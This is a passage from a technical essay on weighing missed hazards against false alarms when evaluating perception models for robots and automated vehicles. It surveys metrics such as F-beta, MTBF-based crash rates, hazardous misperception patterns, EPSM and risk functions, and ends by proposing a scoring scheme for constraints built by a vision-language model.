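| Indoor robot from PAL Robotics | 10.4% | 18 |
| Robot in outdoor crowds (CrowdBot) | 2.8% | 71 |
| Indoor robot among people (HuRoN) | 1.3% | 161 |
| Invented example | 1% | 202 |

These ratios are approximate because each error rate comes from 250 frames. Sampling error alone could put the last figure anywhere from about 150 to 270.

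The formula can also score a robot that treats every moment as hazardous, and so misses no hazards but does no work. At 1% prevalence, this robot scores better than RoboBrain once a miss is weighted as more than about 245 false alarms, so RoboBrain is the best of the three only between 202 and 245. Above that range, keeping the robot still scores best, which means that neither model is good enough for the job.

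### What a balanced benchmark assumes

On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and safe cases, accuracy is 1 minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Ranking models by this accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by expected errors at the robot's workplace, counting each miss as (1 − p)/p false alarms, where p is the share of moments there that are hazardous. If 1% of moments are hazardous, choosing the most accurate model on a balanced benchmark means giving one miss the same weight as 99 false alarms. Accuracy on ordinary recordings gives a miss the same weight as one false alarm.

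A balanced set still measures the two error rates well, because it contains enough hazards to estimate how often they are missed. If both rates are published, a developer can combine them with how common hazards are in a particular workplace and how much worse a miss is there than a false alarm. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires at least the false negative and false positive rates as evidence that perception performs acceptably.

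A model that gives a probability q of a hazard can adapt to any cost ratio. Flagging is cheaper than staying silent when q·C_miss is greater than (1 − q)·C_false, that is, when

q > 1/(1 + cost ratio).

At a ratio of 202, the filter should act on any hazard with a probability above about 0.5%. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that hazards turn up in about 1% of the cases where the model gives them a 1% chance. Farooq and colleagues recorded class probabilities and calibration, but their calibration scores measure confidence in the answer the model chose, so the scores don't show whether a 1% probability of "unsafe" can be trusted when the model answers "safe".

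### Simpler choices

F-beta is a common way to favour recall within a single score:

F_β = (1 + β²)·TP / ((1 + β²)·TP + β²·FN + FP),

where TP is the number of hazards flagged, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary F1 score, and β = 2 gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm. On the balanced frames, F2 is 0.61 for Gemini and 0.78 for RoboBrain. At 1% prevalence and the same error rates, it is 0.30 for Gemini and 0.06 for RoboBrain, so the ranking reverses.

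β² is also not the cost ratio, because the formula gives credit for hazards caught and ignores safe moments that the model left alone. At 1% prevalence, β² has to reach about 109 before the score favours RoboBrain, although the break-even cost ratio is 202.

Another option is to set a maximum acceptable false-alarm rate and compare the recall of the models that stay within it. With a ceiling of 5%, Gemini qualifies with a recall of 56.4% and RoboBrain doesn't qualify. The advantage is that a site manager can convert the ceiling into false alarms per hour. A robot that gets a new answer every 5.1 s, as in the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, receives about 700 answers an hour. Roughly 34 would be false alarms at Gemini's rate and about 450 at RoboBrain's, although many would concern the same object.

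Limiting the false-alarm rate puts productivity first. Where people could be hurt, it makes more sense to set a minimum recall and compare the false-alarm rates of the models that meet it. With a minimum of 85%, only RoboBrain qualifies, and it has a false-alarm rate of 64.4%.

### Counting only errors that change a safety decision

All of these scores penalize every miss equally, whether or not it affects the robot's motion. Philion and colleagues' PKL score accounts for the effect on motion, but it does not distinguish needless caution from missing caution.

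The method in *MTBF Model for AVs* (the abbreviation stands for mean time between failures) keeps the two apart. An error is safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing a needless emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. For a car following another, the dangerous kind satisfies

d_perceived > d_required > d_real,

where d_required is the minimum safe following distance. Suppose that distance is 30 m and the car ahead is 25 m away. Reading the gap as 28 m is an error without consequences, because the software still brakes. Reading it as 35 m is safety-relevant. An undetected car counts as infinitely far away.

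The researchers applied the rule to a laser-based detector on 25,200 recorded frames (1.4 hours of driving). The detector's recall was around 90%. Assuming that the vehicle ahead stood still and the test car drove at the speed limit, only three of the misses, lasting 17 frames in total, could have led to a severe or fatal injury.

The method calculates a crash rate by multiplying the rate of each kind of error by the probability of being in a situation where that error causes a collision, then adding the results. The researchers used German motorway recordings to estimate that probability for missed vehicles, which was 31% at 80 to 100 km/h and 12% at 130 to 180 km/h. They estimated that this detector would cause one severe crash every 25 minutes. Much of that rate comes from counting each of the 17 frames as a separate error. Counting three misses instead gives one crash in about 2.3 hours,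 which is still a worst-case figure for an academic detector working alone.

### How many misses it takes to cause harm

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) addresses how long errors last with hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern has two parts: a driving situation in which a certain wrong action ends in a crash, and the sequences of perception errors that would cause that action.

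One worked case is a stopped car ahead of a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h. Physics and simulation showed that a crash requires braking to lapse for at least 0.48 s, or five frames at ten frames per second. The tracking software keeps tracking a car through eight missed frames and drops it at the ninth, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames of one approach before a crash is possible. Recall doesn't distinguish 14 misses on one approach from 14 misses on separate drives.

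The resulting safety measure is the detector's miss rate on frames from that situation only. For ordinary scenes it was 5.2% over 1,479 frames, with an upper confidence limit of 6.7%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. At the 6.7% limit, and if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in an approach is about 1 in 87,000. With further assumptions about how often cars meet a stopped vehicle, the estimated rate is at most about one such crash per 126 hours of driving.

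Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the estimated risk, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them (4.5%). The sample contained only 67 crowded frames, so the confidence limit rose to 11%. Better data might remove most of this apparent risk.

The assumption of independence is the larger problem, as it is in the safety calculation by Ravichandran and colleagues. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. In the extreme case, where a miss in one frame means a miss in every frame, the chance of a hazardous sequence is the full 6.7%, almost 6,000 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

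### Scoring the effort or injury that an error would cause

Both of the previous methods need to know how the vehicle's own software reacts. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* replaces this with the braking that each error would demand. For an object at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v²/(2(R − v·t)),

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, set to 0.3 s. A car closing at 10 m/s on a stationary object 23 m away needs 2.5 m/s², and at 13 m it needs 5 m/s². A missed object's score is the highest deceleration needed at any point while the detector was missing it. A phantom's score is its average required deceleration multiplied by how long it lasts, which gives the speed lost for no reason. A third score measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

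On two public sets of driving recordings, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the chosen danger thresholds. One system produced more phantom cars than another (40,172 against 36,239) but had a better phantom score, with a third less needless slowing, because its phantoms required less slowing on average. Among missed objects that would have required deceleration of more than 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision above 4 s, so a 4 s threshold would have overlooked them.

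The method rates too many misses as critical. Its first filter checks only whether two vehicles could possibly meet, without using a map of the lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. A stricter overlap test cut the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47. The scores are useful for finding recordings to inspect, as the researchers recommend, but not for estimating a crash rate.

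The scores above treat a missed pedestrian and a missed lorry alike if they demand the same braking. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, add the injury that would follow. Each missed object gets a weight w = c·I, where c, from 0 to 1, expresses how urgently the car needs to see the object, and I, also from 0 to 1, expresses how bad the collision would be. The score for a scene is

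S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …)/(16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …),

so the worst object counts sixteen times and the second worst four times. As an invented example, a detector finds nine of ten objects but misses a child with c = 1 and I = 0.9. If the next object has c = 0.5 and the other eight have c = 0.1, S is 0.23, while the F1 score is 0.95.

The researchers tested the formula on 159 simulated accidents with artificial detectors. In one, the detector missed a car approaching from the left, and over 28 frames S fell from 0.74 to 0.04 while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that the formula penalises such misses, as the researchers designed it to, but they did not check whether S predicts collisions in closed-loop tests. The object score also has no term for phantom detections.

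### Pricing each error by what happens next

A more general measure scores an error by its consequences. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) defines a risk function ρ(s, ε), which gives the expected harm if perception makes error ε while the system is in state s. The controller acts on the wrong estimate, the system moves to a new state, and further errors follow an assumed pattern. The software computes the risk by working backwards from the possible outcomes. A setting α shifts the result from the average outcome towards the worst ones.

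A simple example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, reading the angle as 0.4 still produces a push in the right direction. Reading it as zero produces no push, and the pendulum starts to fall. The two errors are equally large, but ρ is higher for the reading of zero.

Corso and colleagues used ρ in two ways when training a perception network. They added it to the training penalty, so that the network learns to err in the less dangerous direction, and they collected more training images from states where an error matters most:

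w(s) = (highest ρ(s, ε) over all errors) − ρ(s, 0).

This weight is low where a collision is certain even with perfect perception. It is highest where there is just enough time to react.

The method was tested on a system that detects other aircraft by camera and tells its own aircraft to climb or descend. Without avoidance, all 1,000 simulated encounters would have ended in a near collision. Choosing the training images by w(s) cut near collisions by 33%, and adding the training penalty brought the cut to 37%. The penalty alone helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from choosing which situations to train on.

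For a missed hazard, the difference ρ(s, missed) − ρ(s, detected) replaces the single penalty C_miss and varies with the situation. It also depends on which outcomes are penalized. If the measure counts only whether a collision happens, detecting a person too late to avoid hitting them has no value, even though hard braking would make the impact less severe, as it would have in Tempe. EPSM, by contrast, gives its highest urgency to collisions a second away.

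### Who sets the price

All of these methods still require a judgement about how bad a harm is, and converting the ratio into time helps with that. If a false alarm delays the robot by 20 s, a ratio of 202 equates one miss with 67 minutes of delay. But in the simulated drives by Pham and colleagues, only about one missed braking episode in thirty ended in a preventable collision. If the same held for a robot, the break-even point would equate one preventable collision with about 34 hours of delay, which is far too long for a collision that breaks a cup and far too short for one that crushes a hand.

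How much more a missed hazard should count than a false alarm also depends on who is asked, since the company pays for delays caused by false alarms, while workers suffer the injuries caused by missed hazards. Instead of publishing a single weighted score, a developer can let readers choose the weight by publishing the break-even ratio between two models, which is how many false alarms one missed hazard must count for if the models are to score equally.

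Different kinds of harm need separate weights. Salay and colleagues suggest a separate safety argument for each severity level, so that, for example, missing a faster oncoming car counts as hazardous after fewer frames. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, reports a separate violation rate for each safety constraint. A robot can break several constraints in one episode, so adding the rates would count that episode more than once.

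Severity formulas from road accidents do not transfer to slow robots. For example, the formula that Gamerdinger and colleagues use for pedestrians gives a 40-year-old a 14% chance of serious injury or death at an impact speed of zero.

### When the score depends on the planner, or false alarms cause harm

Risk functions and hazardous patterns are specific to one controller, so a developer who replaces the planner has to recompute them. In the stopped-car case, a tracker that dropped a car after three missed frames would lower the dangerous number of missed frames from 14 to 8, even if the detector stayed the same. Replacing the detector is easier, because in Salay and colleagues' scheme only the detector's measured error rates change.

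A more serious objection is that false alarms can also raise the risk of a collision. Corso and colleagues assume that they affect only efficiency, but their test could not have shown otherwise because every encounter contained a real aircraft. The MTBF study leaves false alarms out of its motorway estimate because a one-second phantom detection at 130 km/h causes a severe crash only if the next car follows within 20 m. This may be reasonable on a motorway, but phantoms raised the odds of a collision in the simulated intersection tests by Nascimento and colleagues.

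Even rare harm from false alarms can change the comparison between Gemini and RoboBrain. At 1% prevalence, RoboBrain avoids one miss for every 202 extra false alarms. If one miss in thirty ends in a collision, it avoids one collision for about every 6,000 extra false alarms. If more than one false alarm in 6,000 caused an equally bad collision, RoboBrain would be the more dangerous model, however delay is weighted.

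### A proposal for scoring VLM-built constraints

A test of VLM-built constraints could combine these ideas. The following scheme is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it. Each simulated scene would run twice with the same start, goal and nominal controller, once with correct constraints and once with the VLM's, including the VLM's real delay. The scorer would then compute

J = Σ π·(T + Σ C_k·N_k),

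where the outer sum runs over scenes. π is how often the robot's ordinary work produces such a scene, T is the extra time taken with the VLM's constraints, N_k is the number of extra entries into truly hazardous space that could cause harm of type k, and C_k is the price of that harm in minutes of delay. If a phantom region makes the filter push the robot into a person, the score counts harm as well as lost time. A miss that doesn't change the motion costs nothing.

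In an invented example, model X causes 4 spills, 1 contact with a person and 10 minutes of delay over 1,000 ordinary trips. Over the same number of trips, model Y causes 1 spill, no contacts and 100 minutes of delay. If a spill counts as 10 minutes of delay, X totals 50 minutes plus the weight given to the contact, and Y totals 110 minutes. Y is better if a contact counts as more than 60 minutes. But if Y's false detections also caused one contact with a person, X would be better whatever weight a contact was given.

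Hazards are rare, so most runs on random scenes would contain none. The test could use the weight w(s) from Corso and colleagues to select scenes where an error matters most, then use π to restore their true frequency. It should also use at least two nominal controllers, one that heads for the hazard and one that does ordinary work, because the ranking of models can change with the controller. Publishing N_k and T separately would let a hospital and a warehouse apply their own penalties to the same runs.
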